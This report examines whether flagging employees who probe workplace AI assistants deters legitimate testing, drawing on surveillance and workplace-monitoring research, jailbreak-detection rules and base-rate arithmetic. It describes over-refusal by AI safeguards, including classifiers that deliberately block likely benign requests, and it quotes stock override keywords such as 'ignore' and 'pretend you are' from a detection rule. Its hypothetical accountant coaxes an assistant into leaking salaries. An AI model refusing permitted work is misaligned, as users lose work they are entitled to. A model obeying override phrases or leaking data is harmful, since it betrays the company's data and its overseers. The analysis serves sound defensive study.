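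Every three days for six weeks, participants received a prompt on their phone or computer, 19 in all. Each prompt was a notification and a short news article on a sensitive subject, such as online dating or health apps. Participants were randomized again at every prompt, with a 70% chance of receiving a version that mentioned data collection and a 30% chance of receiving one that did not. For abortion, the version that mentioned data collection described women deleting period-tracking apps because of how the data might be used, while the other reported a new ban in some US states. Participants believed the study was about how people read news online.

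The researchers then measured three things. They asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on the subject online. They also asked participants to search for sensitive information about it, and counted them as comfortable only if they pasted in a link to what they had found. For some subjects, the researchers also asked a personal question, such as whether the participant had been vaccinated against COVID, and let people decline to answer it online.

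After the surveillance version, people rated their comfort with sharing an opinion 0.17 points lower than they otherwise did. The odds ratio, which is the factor by which the odds of doing something change, was 0.87 for searching and 0.77 for the personal question. If someone otherwise had an 80% chance of doing each, or odds of four to one, the chance would fall to about 78% for searching and just over 75% for the personal question.

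Festic and colleagues describe the effects as small. Women rated their comfort with sharing opinions 0.36 points lower than men did, a gap about twice the size of the surveillance version's effect. The researchers estimate that the effect plausibly ranged from a fall of 0.50 points to a rise of 0.17, depending on the person. They think the rare increases may have come from people who resented the threat to their freedom and pushed back.

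#### Why the effect was clearer within people than between them

The 0.17-point drop comes from comparing each participant's answers at different prompts. The researchers also compared participants with one another, to see whether those who had received the surveillance version more often were less comfortable overall. The link was significant for searching, but not for sharing opinions or answering personal questions.

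Festic and colleagues conclude that the effect is mainly an immediate reaction. Someone reads about data collection, hesitates over the next question, and behaves normally again three days later. That would fit what Preibusch saw after the Snowden disclosures.

The experiment was also poorly suited to finding a lasting difference between people. Everyone had a 70% chance of receiving the surveillance version at each prompt, so most participants would have received it between 11 and 15 times out of 19, and there was no unexposed group for comparison. Participants' starting levels of comfort also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.82 points, nearly five times the effect the researchers were looking for. For sharing opinions, they estimated that someone who always received the surveillance version would score 0.42 points lower than someone who never did, but the margin of error was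 too wide to exclude zero, so they could have missed a lasting effect of that size.

A preliminary analysis of the experiment, *Temporal Dynamics of Chilling Effects of Dataveillance* (Odermatt, Kappeler and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the effect on disclosing personal information built up over the six weeks.

#### How watched the participants felt

The surveillance articles barely increased people's sense of being watched. Participants rated statements such as "My every move is watched online" from 1 to 5, and the average rating was 3.77 after the surveillance version and 3.69 after the plain one. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and changes over time, the increase was 0.04 points. They excluded two of the 19 topics, online grooming and household electricity, because the surveillance articles on them had not raised the sense of being watched.

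It is unclear why comfort with sharing opinions fell about four times as much as the feeling of being watched rose. The statements may capture a settled belief about the internet and miss a passing unease. The surveillance articles may also have made the topics themselves seem more dangerous. Someone who has just read about women deleting health apps in a hurry may be less keen to discuss abortion online, even if she doesn't feel watched herself. The random draw shows that the articles caused the drop in comfort, but not that they did so by making people feel watched.

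The experiment also measured how comfortable people felt about posting an opinion, not whether they posted it, and people often post things despite feeling uneasy. The search task and the personal question are better evidence because they required a small action, but participants took that action for a university they said they trusted. In later discussion groups with 33 of them, some said they held back more in everyday life than in the study, and Festic and colleagues think the experiment probably understates the real effect. They also point out that participants already lived with constant data collection, so the experiment measured only the effect of one more reminder. Both points are reasonable, although people who come to a university to discuss surveillance may overstate how careful they usually are.

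### Refusing to answer in Kazakhstan

Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, ran an experiment in Kazakhstan, where people had more to fear than the Swiss participants, who had little. The Kazakh government monitors social media, and security forces killed hundreds of people and arrested thousands during protests in January 2022. In November 2023, 5,025 people completed Karpa's online survey. Before the main questions, one group read a reminder that the government might be able to access information about their online activity, another read an assurance that encryption kept their answers confidential, and a control group read only ordinary instructions.

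All three groups then answered sensitive questions about whether it was justified to protest for political change, to help Russia avoid Western sanctions, and for Russia to invade Ukraine. A fourth question, about working more than 50 hours a week, served as a check. Respondents could choose "Prefer not to answer", and Karpa treated a rise in that response as self-censorship. This measure is closer to real behavior than a rating of comfort, because the respondent withholds an answer.

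The reminder raised refusals on the sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points on average and had no effect on the question about working hours. (One table in the paper gives the increase as 0.003, but the text and the raw percentages both support 3.3 points.) The control group refused to answer the sensitive questions about 31% of the time, so the reminder led roughly one in twenty of those who would otherwise have answered to refuse.

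Most of the effect came from the question about protests, the one closest to people's own lives. The result for the invasion question was borderline, and the one for sanctions was not significant. This suggests that people changed their behavior mainly when they recognized a particular danger.

Karpa also found that the reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and by 0.9 points among those who did not. Those who followed foreign media were more willing to answer in general. Karpa suggests that they had a better idea of which subjects were risky, but adds that the others may already have been refusing so often that a reminder could hardly make a difference.

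The promise of privacy had no effect. Karpa suggests that people may react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it, or that the message was too mild. Respondents also had reason to doubt the promise, because the survey company paid them through their phone numbers, and people in Kazakhstan have to register their SIM cards with an identity document.

### Studies that found little or nothing

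Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, acknowledges that people have doubted chilling effects for as long as the idea has existed. Some research supports these doubts, including several studies in Festic and colleagues' review of the field.

The largest of these studies concerns a German law on online hate speech (NetzDG). Maaß and colleagues (2024) examined more than 33,000 posts and 7 million comments on ten public Facebook pages belonging to German parties and media outlets. In the two months after the law took effect, the share of comments deleted per post rose slightly, but the number and tone of comments showed no further sign of self-censorship. This result is hard to dismiss because it draws on so many real comments. However, the law threatened platforms with fines for failing to remove illegal content and created no new penalties for the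 people who wrote it. Employees flagged for probing AI safety limits may risk much more than a deleted comment.

The threat to individuals was severe in Hong Kong, where Mak and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same 504 residents before and after the national security law came into force. They found no direct chilling effect on what people expressed on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but they responded by managing their privacy more carefully, and they became more politically engaged. So fear can make people more cautious about how they speak without making them say less. However, the study relied on self-reports, and residents who feared the law most may have been reluctant to tell a survey what they did on Facebook.

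Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) tested whether teaching people about data collection makes them more inhibited. They taught some of their 500 participants, mostly female Austrian students, facts about data collection and taught others practical ways to protect their privacy. Neither had a significant effect on behavior, and the group taught facts reported less of a chilling effect over time. Karpa found that better-informed people reacted more strongly, but his informed respondents knew which opinions could get them into trouble, whereas the Austrian students learned how data collection works. Explaining how a system works may calm people if the explanation contains no particular threat to them.

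Penney describes an earlier experiment by Hermstrüwer and Dickert in which participants risked having embarrassing behavior made public online. Hermstrüwer and Dickert found little evidence of a chilling effect and concluded that privacy scholars had exaggerated the danger. They also warned that participants had partly chosen their own exposure, so those who agreed to it may have already planned to behave conventionally.

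Surveys that ask people whether they hold back can produce larger figures. In a 2020 Swiss survey that Festic and colleagues cite, between 20% and 45% of respondents said they did, depending on the activity. If Penney is right that people often conform without noticing, surveys will miss part of the effect. They may also exaggerate it, because it is easy to say you hold back on a survey even if you don't.

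### Would the effect be stronger at work?

None of these studies measured whether people stop testing what an AI system will refuse. The participants read encyclopedia articles, searched the web, posted on Facebook or answered surveys. The closest work that Festic and colleagues mention is a qualitative study of household voice assistants in the Netherlands. In it, Mols and colleagues (2022) looked at people's worries about surveillance and how these might change what they do at home, but not at attempts to find the assistants' limits.

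Any estimate for the accountant therefore depends on how her situation compares with these. An obvious difference is that her employer knows who she is. Penney's Wikipedia readers were mostly anonymous among millions, and the NSA was unlikely to take an interest in any one of them. Festic and colleagues cite a 1975 theory that surveillance inhibits people by singling them out, which makes them want to be anonymous again. A flag on a named account singles someone out much more directly than a news story does. The pseudonyms in Microsoft's software might soften the effect, but a written promise of confidentiality didn't make Karpa's respondents any more willing to speak. An employee whose employer can switch the pseudonyms off has a similar reason to doubt such a promise.

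An employer also has power over an employee's pay. Daoust-Braun and colleagues surveyed 898 Swiss internet users and found that people who expected more negative consequences from searching, expressing opinions or disclosing personal information online were more likely to hold back from doing so, even after allowing for privacy concerns, age, gender and education. The survey can't establish whether the expectation came before the holding back, but it suggests that a believable threat of discipline would strengthen the effect of being watched. However, the governments of Kazakhstan and Hong Kong can punish people far more severely than an employer can, and the measured effects there were small or absent. The watcher's power may matter less than whether people clearly expect a particular act to get them into trouble.

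Having a good reason to test would probably not make employees much less sensitive to the risk of being flagged. Daoust-Braun and colleagues also asked people how strongly they felt the need to do each activity. Those who felt a stronger need held back less overall, but the link between expected consequences and holding back was about as strong for them as for everyone else. If the same is true at work, the accountant is more likely than an indifferent colleague to test the assistant, but the prospect of a flag reduces her willingness about as much as it would anyone else's.

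Company rules could make employees more or less cautious. Reading Wikipedia was legal before and after June 2013, so the people who stopped were not obeying a rule. An AI policy that bans attempts to get around the assistant's restrictions would give employees a specific warning, like the one in Karpa's protest question. A policy that allows staff to test the assistant should have the opposite effect, but none of these studies gave people explicit permission to do what worried them. The nearest equivalent is Karpa's privacy message, which promised respondents that nobody would see their answers but did not tell them that any answer was acceptable.

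The effect may weaken over time. Employees who see the same monitoring notice every morning could stop noticing it, much as the privacy habits people adopted after the Snowden disclosures faded. But if the compliance department warned a colleague, the whole office would probably hear of it, and unlike the general notice, this would be news of an actual consequence.

Employees can also do some of their testing elsewhere. Unlike the accountant, the scriptwriter who wants realistic chatbot dialogue for his training video can use a public chatbot at home, and his employer loses only the knowledge that he did it.

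The size of the effect determines whether flagging is worthwhile at the hypothetical company with fifty well-meaning testers, where it prevents one theft and a theft does as much harm as a missed fault. If one test in ten finds a serious fault, flagging does more harm than good once it deters more than ten testers, or 20%. Karpa's reminder deterred about 5% of those who would otherwise have answered, well below that threshold. Penney's estimate for Wikipedia is 25%, which is above the threshold, but it drops to 10% after he subtracts the fall in Wikipedia's overall traffic.

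These percentages measure different things, and a drop in page views doesn't show how many people changed their behavior. They also reflect reactions to reminders and news stories, which are weaker deterrents than flagging a named employee. But if employees react to monitoring about as mildly as Karpa's respondents did, too few useful tests would be lost to settle whether the company should flag employees. Thieves might then hardly react either, and the company would have to justify flagging by the thieves it catches rather than those it deters.

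## What monitoring does to experimentation and rule-breaking at work

Unlike volunteers in a surveillance experiment, monitored employees have to keep working for the same manager afterward. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied *electronic monitoring* at work, meaning employers' use of technology to record and analyze what their staff do. Many of their subjects answered phones in call centers or did short tasks in laboratories, and none of the studies described here involved people testing an AI system. The research can still show whether people who know their employer is watching do better work, keep useful discoveries to themselves or break more rules.

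### Small effects on average

Daniel Ravid, a management researcher, led the larger of two recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The version published in 2022 found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and it found more stress among monitored workers. It combined 94 samples and 23,461 people, up from 73 samples and 17,512 people in a 2020 draft by Ravid, White and colleagues, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*.

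*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples from much the same literature and reached similar conclusions. Both papers report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 draft | Siegel and colleagues, 2022 |
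|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Sense of invaded privacy | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.64) | not reported |
| Rule-breaking | not reported | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress between people. Siegel and colleagues argue that small effects can add up over years of monitoring, which is plausible, though they can't show it with their data.

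It is also unclear how much of the stress comes from the monitoring itself. Siegel and colleagues found no relationship between monitoring and stress in laboratory studies, where researchers usually decide who is monitored, but a correlation of 0.16 in workplaces. They conclude that laboratory studies underestimate the effect because participants' salaries don't depend on the result. But they also note that simple, repetitive jobs are the easiest to monitor and may be stressful even without monitoring.

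Cornelius König, one of Siegel's co-authors, reviewed the wider field in *Electronic Monitoring at Work* (2024). He describes the overall effect on performance as neutral and suggests that opposing effects may cancel out. The 2020 draft supports this, because its results varied a lot from study to study. Ravid and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between monitoring and performance lies between −0.18 and 0.28 in 80% of settings. An average near zero could therefore include workplaces where monitoring makes people try harder and others where it makes them hold back.

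Some of the variation depends on how the employer monitors. In the draft, employees had better attitudes to their work where monitoring was more open (a correlation of 0.24). Where it was more invasive, they had worse attitudes (−0.17) and performed worse (−0.22, based on only six samples). Too few studies had examined stress to show whether openness reduces it.

Prompt monitoring is probably one of the more invasive forms of workplace monitoring. Ravid and colleagues rank monitoring people's thoughts and feelings, for instance through the content of personal email, as more invasive than tracking their location, which they rank as more invasive than measuring typing speed. An employee's prompts can include half-formed ideas and questions she would be embarrassed to ask a colleague.

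### Useful work that nobody assigned

The accountant's test of the AI assistant is not part of her assigned work, so a study of how monitoring affects assigned work would not measure it. Psychologists use the term *contextual performance* for helpful things people do beyond their formal duties. The 2020 draft found no relationship between monitoring and contextual performance (−0.01, from nine samples) or between monitoring and learning (−0.01, from five).

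This is some evidence against a large loss of initiative. A less reassuring result is that more invasive monitoring was associated with lower contextual performance than less invasive monitoring, with a correlation of −0.19. But the confidence interval runs from −0.51 to 0.13, so the data are consistent with a serious loss, no loss or a small gain. Contextual performance also includes behavior that no security tool would flag, such as helping a colleague with her workload.

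Ethan Bernstein of Harvard Business School studied experimentation more directly. For *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), he placed students on the assembly lines of a huge mobile phone factory in China without telling the other workers that the students were researchers. The students found that workers had invented faster ways to do their tasks and hid them from managers by going back to the official method when one came by.

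Bernstein then put curtains around a few randomly chosen lines so that managers could no longer watch the workers. Output on those lines rose by 10% to 15%. He attributes the gain partly to workers being freer to try improvements and share them with the rest of the line, and partly to fewer distractions.

This is the best evidence that observation can suppress useful experiments, but the factory differed from the accountant's office. The observers were managers walking past, and the curtain hid a group of workers who could still see one another. The workers were improving a process they knew well, and the factory could count finished phones to see whether their ideas worked, whereas nobody can measure the results of an AI test that was never run.

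The factory workers had also kept experimenting but hidden it from managers, and something similar could happen with AI testing. Suppose the accountant types her salary prompt and the assistant gives her the list. To report the fault, she must tell her employer that she tried to get around its rules. If she keeps quiet, the company has a flag in its log but doesn't know that the assistant is leaking salaries.

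### Whether monitored people break more rules

Siegel and colleagues expected that monitoring might reduce rule-breaking, which is one reason employers buy it, or might increase it by signaling distrust. They found slightly more rule-breaking among monitored employees, a correlation of 0.09. If an employer monitored half its staff, that correlation would mean that about 54.5% of monitored employees were in the half of staff who broke the most rules, compared with 45.5% of unmonitored employees.

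Only 11 samples measured this, and all but one came from real workplaces. Causation could run the other way, because employers have good reason to install cameras when stock keeps disappearing. The studies also relied on employees' reports about themselves or their coworkers, and they counted offenses such as browsing the web during working hours.

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, tried to establish whether monitoring causes rule-breaking. They first surveyed just over 100 US employees and found that monitored employees were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions and steal office equipment. They then gave another 200 employees a series of tasks, told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone a chance to cheat. The employees who were told they were under surveillance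 cheated more than the others.

Thiel and colleagues explain this by saying that monitoring made people feel less responsible for their own actions. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person overseeing the surveillance was responsible for how they behaved. The effect was weaker among participants who felt fairly treated. The researchers manipulated fairness by varying how respectfully the administrator dealt with participants and whether they received a promised cash reward.

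If the same happens in offices, flagging could reduce useful testing even among employees who aren't afraid of it. The accountant might assume that a company that records every prompt already knows what its assistant can reveal, and leave testing to the security team. Thiel and colleagues didn't study this, and cheating on a task is very different from declining to look for a fault. But their explanation suggests that this problem would need a different remedy from fear, because permission to test wouldn't help her much if she thinks testing is somebody else's job.

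#### Evidence that checks do deter

Other research supports the defenders of flagging. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes a field experiment with 768 telemarketers who asked people for donations. They earned bonuses for exceeding their pledge targets, so they had a reason to invent pledges. Managers called back a fraction of the donors and deducted unconfirmed pledges from the totals that counted toward bonuses. The researchers then made these checks seem weaker than they were by altering the number of bad calls reported to employees. Some employees cheated more, though many did not.

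The telemarketers knew what was being checked and what the penalty was, while Thiel's participants were under general surveillance. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter a specific offense when a quick response follows, and they cite theft by restaurant workers. An insider-risk tool also has a specific target, but employees may know as little about its settings as the accountant does. Explaining the settings would probably deter more people, but if the company didn't make clear that legitimate testing was allowed, those deterred would include the accountant as well as thieves.

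Monitoring can improve the behavior it targets but cause problems elsewhere. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored their mistakes. Monitoring improved the students' work only when mistakes carried harsh penalties, but it made them substantially less punctual whatever the penalty. It had no effect on theft, and 10% of the students stole. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* reports a 2020 study in which electronically monitored truck drivers became less likely to exceed their legal driving hours but more likely to crash.

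A security team that counts attempted jailbreaks could make a similar mistake. If attempts fell after a warning to staff, the warning would look like a success whether it had stopped thieves or people who would have reported faults.

Any of these effects may fade. König told Scientific American that monitored workers often improve briefly and then return to their old routines. He pointed to growing evidence that even police body cameras don't significantly change behavior in the long run.

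### Whether a security purpose changes the reaction

Defenders of flagging can object that most of this research is about employers who want people to work faster. An insider-risk tool doesn't count keystrokes or rank people by output, and an employee who never triggers it may hardly notice it, so the findings on stress and resentment may not apply.

Ravid and colleagues sorted monitoring by its stated purpose, which allows a partial test. One category covered performance appraisal, loss prevention and profit. Another covered administration and safety, including monitoring that protects employees and organizations from harm, such as police body cameras. Software that guards against data theft could belong in either. In the 2020 draft, employees' attitudes had a correlation of −0.20 with monitoring in the first category and 0.05 with monitoring in the second. The difference was statistically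 significant, but the second figure came from only three samples.

Ravid and colleagues say that monitoring in the first category is meant to hold individuals accountable and often leads to rewards or punishments. A flag that can end in a disciplinary case fits that description better than it fits protection, which is how an employer would naturally describe it. The accountant may see the software more as a way to catch employees doing something wrong than as a way to protect everyone.

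The stated purpose of monitoring made little difference to stress. The draft's correlations between monitoring and stress were 0.15 for performance and loss prevention, 0.16 for administration and safety, and 0.19 when no reason was stated. Siegel and colleagues also found no clear effect of purpose in 2022. *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, a later survey by Siegel, König and Jörg, covered more than 360 blue-collar workers at 29 German organizations. More monitoring went with more stress, and it didn't matter whether workers thought the aim was to control them or to help them develop. Neither a manager who consulted staff nor an influential works council, which represents employees within a company, made a detectable difference. None of these studies separated data security from other purposes, so they can't rule out a milder reaction to monitoring for that purpose.

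The defenders have a better argument based on how security tools operate. In Siegel and colleagues' 2022 analysis, the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 when it didn't. Job satisfaction also suffered most where there was feedback or a performance target. Few studies examined these features, but if the pattern holds, software that stays silent until it raises an alert should be less stressful than a screen showing a running score.

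Who can see the data also seems to matter. *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025), published by the German university FAU, describes a study in which 886 people responded to workplace scenarios. They found monitoring more invasive of their privacy and worried more about being evaluated when managers could see the data. An employer that keeps prompts within the security team might therefore cause less anxiety than one that sends them to employees' managers. However, the scenarios were imagined, and the study did not measure whether participants would change their behavior at work.

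The reason an employer gives for relaxing its monitoring can also matter. Scientific American describes a 2024 study of remote workers on Upwork, a freelancing platform. Top performers' productivity fell by nearly 20% when they were allowed to switch off monitoring without being told why, but not when they were told they had earned the privilege with their good work. This suggests that some monitoring supports performance, and that a company could exempt trusted people without losing that benefit, as long as it tells them it trusts them.

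### Keeping expertise from an AI model

Employees can also hold back because their employer might use recorded calls, documents and screen activity to train AI systems that do some of the same work. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) tested how people respond when they learn that companies can do this. In early 2025, they recruited 1,039 full-time US workers through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take surveys, and randomly assigned them to watch one of two videos, each about two minutes long. Both showed AI performing office tasks, but only one explained that such systems can learn from workplace surveillance.

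People who saw that explanation were less willing to document their work, record a demonstration of their skills or accept extra monitoring. Those who had work-related material in personal messages or personal AI accounts were also less willing to share it. Cullen and colleagues combined these answers into an index of withholding, which was 35% higher in this group than in the control group. People were only reporting what they would do, and they may have sounded more defiant just after watching a video about AI copying their skills than they would be in front of their manager.

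The researchers therefore also asked whether participants would let an AI system learn from their survey answers, which they could actually hand over. Most were willing, and the video reduced that willingness by only 3%. The effect was much larger in a newer draft from March 2026, which Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarizes. In that version, 971 participants could earn a $10 bonus by sharing their past survey data. Of those who had seen the explanation, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the control group. This is stronger evidence because refusing cost them money, although the data came from a side job, not their main employer.

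A simple bargaining model shows why withholding can be rational. Suppose a worker produces output worth θ, the employer could get output worth α from an AI system without her, and she receives a share γ of whatever her presence adds. Her future wage is then

wage = γ × (θ − α), or zero if α is larger than θ

If her work is worth $100,000 a year and her share is one half, she earns $50,000 without an AI system. If records of her work help train a system that can produce $40,000 of output without her, her presence adds only $60,000 and her wage falls to $30,000. She can keep α low by withholding her knowledge today. In the model, workers may do this even though it takes effort and reduces the company's output in the meantime.

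Protecting one's expertise is a different motive from fear of being flagged. Permission to test or a pseudonym may reassure a worker who fears being flagged, but neither would help one who wants to protect her expertise, because an AI system can learn from anonymous records of permitted work. Cullen and colleagues propose that workers collectively own their data and bargain over it.

The two motives also affect different information. The worker in the model withholds what she already knows, while the accountant gives up a chance to learn something her employer doesn't know either. The 35% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many AI tests flagging prevents. However, a skilled tester might have both motives if she suspects that her employer will use her best prompts to automate her role.

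### Whether probing moves to personal accounts

Employees who don't want their employer to see their prompts can use a personal AI account. Among the workers Cullen and colleagues surveyed, 86% had tried AI tools at work, and 60% said their prompt history on non-work accounts contained information relevant to their jobs. About 70% believed their employer monitored their communications. The figures come from academic research rather than a security vendor, but people who take paid online surveys may use AI more than other workers do.

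The survey can't show whether monitoring drove people to their personal accounts. Some employers may not provide an AI tool, and some employees may prefer the one they use at home. A history of work-related prompts also isn't evidence of probing, since most people presumably want help with an email or a spreadsheet.

The closest evidence comes from the same experiment, in which Cullen and colleagues asked participants to imagine that their employer was monitoring them and to say how they would respond. Those who had learned about AI training scored 19% higher on an index of responses such as slowing down or avoiding monitored systems, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even a clear result would not have shown that monitoring alone causes these responses, because the experiment varied what participants knew about AI training, not whether they were monitored.

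Other research makes it likely that some employees will switch to unmonitored tools. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, a research summary from a business ethics organization, cites work suggesting that monitoring may increase rule-breaking more among employees who are used to autonomy, partly because they avoid monitoring to regain a sense of freedom. Ravid gave Scientific American the example of people who tap their keyboards now and then while reading a book at lunch, and opening a chatbot on a personal phone is even easier.

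If monitoring pushes employees to probe AI models from personal accounts, the company may end up less secure. An employee who wants to know whether an AI model will disclose the terms of a confidential contract can test the AI assistant she uses at work, where the contract stays within systems her employer controls. If she pastes the contract into a personal account instead, she gives it to an outside company, and her employer's logs may not show it.

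Unlike the accountant, the scriptwriter can move his probing in this way. If people like the scriptwriter leave, a larger share of flags will come from people with an interest in the company's data, including both the thief and the accountant.

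## How often flags fall on people with legitimate purposes

An employee can set off a jailbreak detector without probing an AI's safety limits. Splunk makes software that companies use to search their security logs, and it publishes detection rules for its customers. One rule looks for jailbreak attempts in prompts to Microsoft 365 Copilot. Splunk's *M365 Copilot Jailbreak Attempts* gives the rule in full, so anyone can work out by hand which prompts it would flag.

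The rule first picks out prompts that contain any of six phrases: "act as", "bypass", "ignore", "override", "pretend you are" and "rules=". It then adds 3 points each time "ignore", "bypass" or "override" appears and 4 for "rules=". The role-playing phrases score highly only in certain combinations. The rule flags any prompt that scores 2 or more.

The rule would flag an employee who pastes in a long email and types "Ignore the second paragraph and summarize the rest", because the word "ignore" scores 3 points. It would also flag a hospital administrator who asks for a shorter version of a leaflet on heart bypass surgery. In each case, Splunk would by default add 20 points to the user's risk score, with a message that the user "attempted M365 Copilot Jailbreak", rather than send an alert straight to an analyst.

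Splunk labels the rule experimental, warns that its researchers haven't fully tested it, and ships it switched off. An administrator must also export the prompts from Microsoft's Purview and load them into Splunk before the rule can work. Splunk's list of known false positives includes people discussing AI ethics research, security professionals testing a system, and developers writing training materials on AI safety. The accountant who tests her company's assistant and the scriptwriter who works on security training videos would both fit that list quite well.

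A trained classifier such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields analyzes more than single words, so it should do much better on the email. How accurate it needs to be depends on how rare real attacks are.

### What a flag is worth when attacks are rare

The figures in this example are invented for illustration. A company has 10,000 employees, and each sends 20 prompts a day to the AI assistant, which makes 200,000 prompts. Two of them are malicious. The company's detector catches 90% of malicious prompts, or 1.8 a day on average. It also has a *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless prompts that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are right is then

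malicious prompts flagged ÷ (malicious prompts flagged + harmless prompts flagged)

With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that is 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 200), or just under 1%. An employee who works 250 days a year sends 5,000 prompts, and if the errors are independent of one another, the chance that she gets at least one flag without doing anything wrong is

1 − (1 − false-positive rate)^5,000

The table compares that detector with one that makes a hundredth as many mistakes.

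| | False-positive rate of 0.1% | False-positive rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts flagged per day | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Harmless prompts flagged per day | about 200 | about 2 |
| Share of flags that are right | under 1% | about 47% |
| Innocent employee's chance of at least one flag in a year | about 99% | about 5% |

At this company, a detector that correctly clears 99.9% of harmless prompts would produce three times as many false flags a day as the 66 data-security alerts an average organization gets, by Borges's figures. Slightly more than half of the better detector's flags would still be false, and it would flag almost 500 innocent employees over a year.

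Defenders of flagging can answer that a security team weighs a flag together with other signals. This is a good answer when errors are random, because a random error rarely coincides with a second warning sign.

The calculation so far leaves out well-meaning testers like the accountant. Suppose that together they send ten jailbreak attempts a day, and the detector catches nine. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the share of flags that fall on malicious people drops from 47% to 14%. If the detector never mislabeled a harmless prompt, the share would rise only to 17%.

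Greater accuracy could even make the accountant more nervous. At the 0.1% rate, nearly all her colleagues eventually get a flag, and a manager who knows this has little reason to call her in over hers. At the 0.001% rate, only one innocent colleague in twenty gets a flag in a given year, so hers stands out, and the reviewer has learned that about half of such flags (or one in seven, if many colleagues also test the assistant) are on people with bad intentions. The more accurate detector is much better for an employee who only wanted an email summarized, but it may not be better for one who tests the assistant.

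### Why the same people get flagged repeatedly

The yearly figures of 99% and 5% are based on the assumption that errors are independent of each other. But errors depend on what people write about, and most people write about the same things every day.

If half of the more accurate detector's roughly 500 mistakes a year fall on 200 employees in security, IT and legal compliance, each of those employees has about a 71% chance of at least one false flag in a year. For each of the other 9,800 employees, the chance is 2.5%. The company's average error rate is unchanged, and most of the staff would truthfully report no problems with the detector.

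*The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a personal blog post by Vaughan about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, lists words that appear to have set off the company's cyber-risk classifier. Some are ordinary programming terms, such as "token", which can mean the data that proves a user has logged in, and "payload", which can mean any data that a program sends. Vaughan thinks the classifier reacts to words appearing together, regardless of whose system the user is working on. He bases this largely on users' bug reports, so it is an informed guess.

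Errors also cluster within a conversation, because one suspicious sentence can get several messages blocked. In the spring of 2026, the technology site PiunikaWeb reported complaints from security researchers who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. They said that once something in a conversation had triggered the safeguards, even a simple follow-up message could be refused, and they had to start over.

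False flags tend to cluster on the same people, which weakens the defenders' argument about combining signals. Microsoft's severity ratings probably rate a diligent tester as a higher risk than a casual snoop, and they could also count a security analyst's weekly false flags against her.

### Requests that Anthropic's models refuse

Most of AI providers' public disputes about false positives concern refused requests rather than flags on people. A user whose request is refused loses some time or gets an answer from a weaker model, while a flag creates a record that someone may later hold against the user. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models, and when a classifier blocks a request, another Claude model may answer instead, which the company calls a fallback.

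Complaints grew in April 2026 after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, a summary of reporting by The Register, counts more than 30 complaints that month on Claude Code's GitHub issue tracker. Users described refusals of prompts in Russian, material for a cybersecurity course, and work on the structure of biological molecules. In *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, an apparent Cursor employee blamed Anthropic's filters for "a lot of false positives on legit code".

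An error rate can't be calculated from thirty reports because the number of harmless requests that went through is unknown. Many users will also have rephrased a refused question or switched models without reporting the refusal.

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes one refusal. Helton, who writes about red-team work, asked Claude Code for interesting patterns in some new options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically while a programmer manages code. The request was refused with a notice about "violative cyber content". Helton applied for verified access, which loosens restrictions for users who prove their identity and purpose, and Anthropic approved him a few days later.

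#### Errors that Anthropic chose to make

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it wrote that the model's safeguards "trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions". That rate includes the times they were right to trigger. It also counts sessions, each of which may contain many prompts, so it can't be added to the table above. At 5%, someone who opens one session every working day would trigger the safeguards about 12 times a year. An employer that turned each of those events into a flag would soon have flagged most of its staff.

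Many of these refusals were deliberate. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it sets its classifiers to block some requests "that we know are likely benign" as a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so someone who finds a small hole in the safeguards will usually unblock only requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

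Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. The US government then imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that this classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure.

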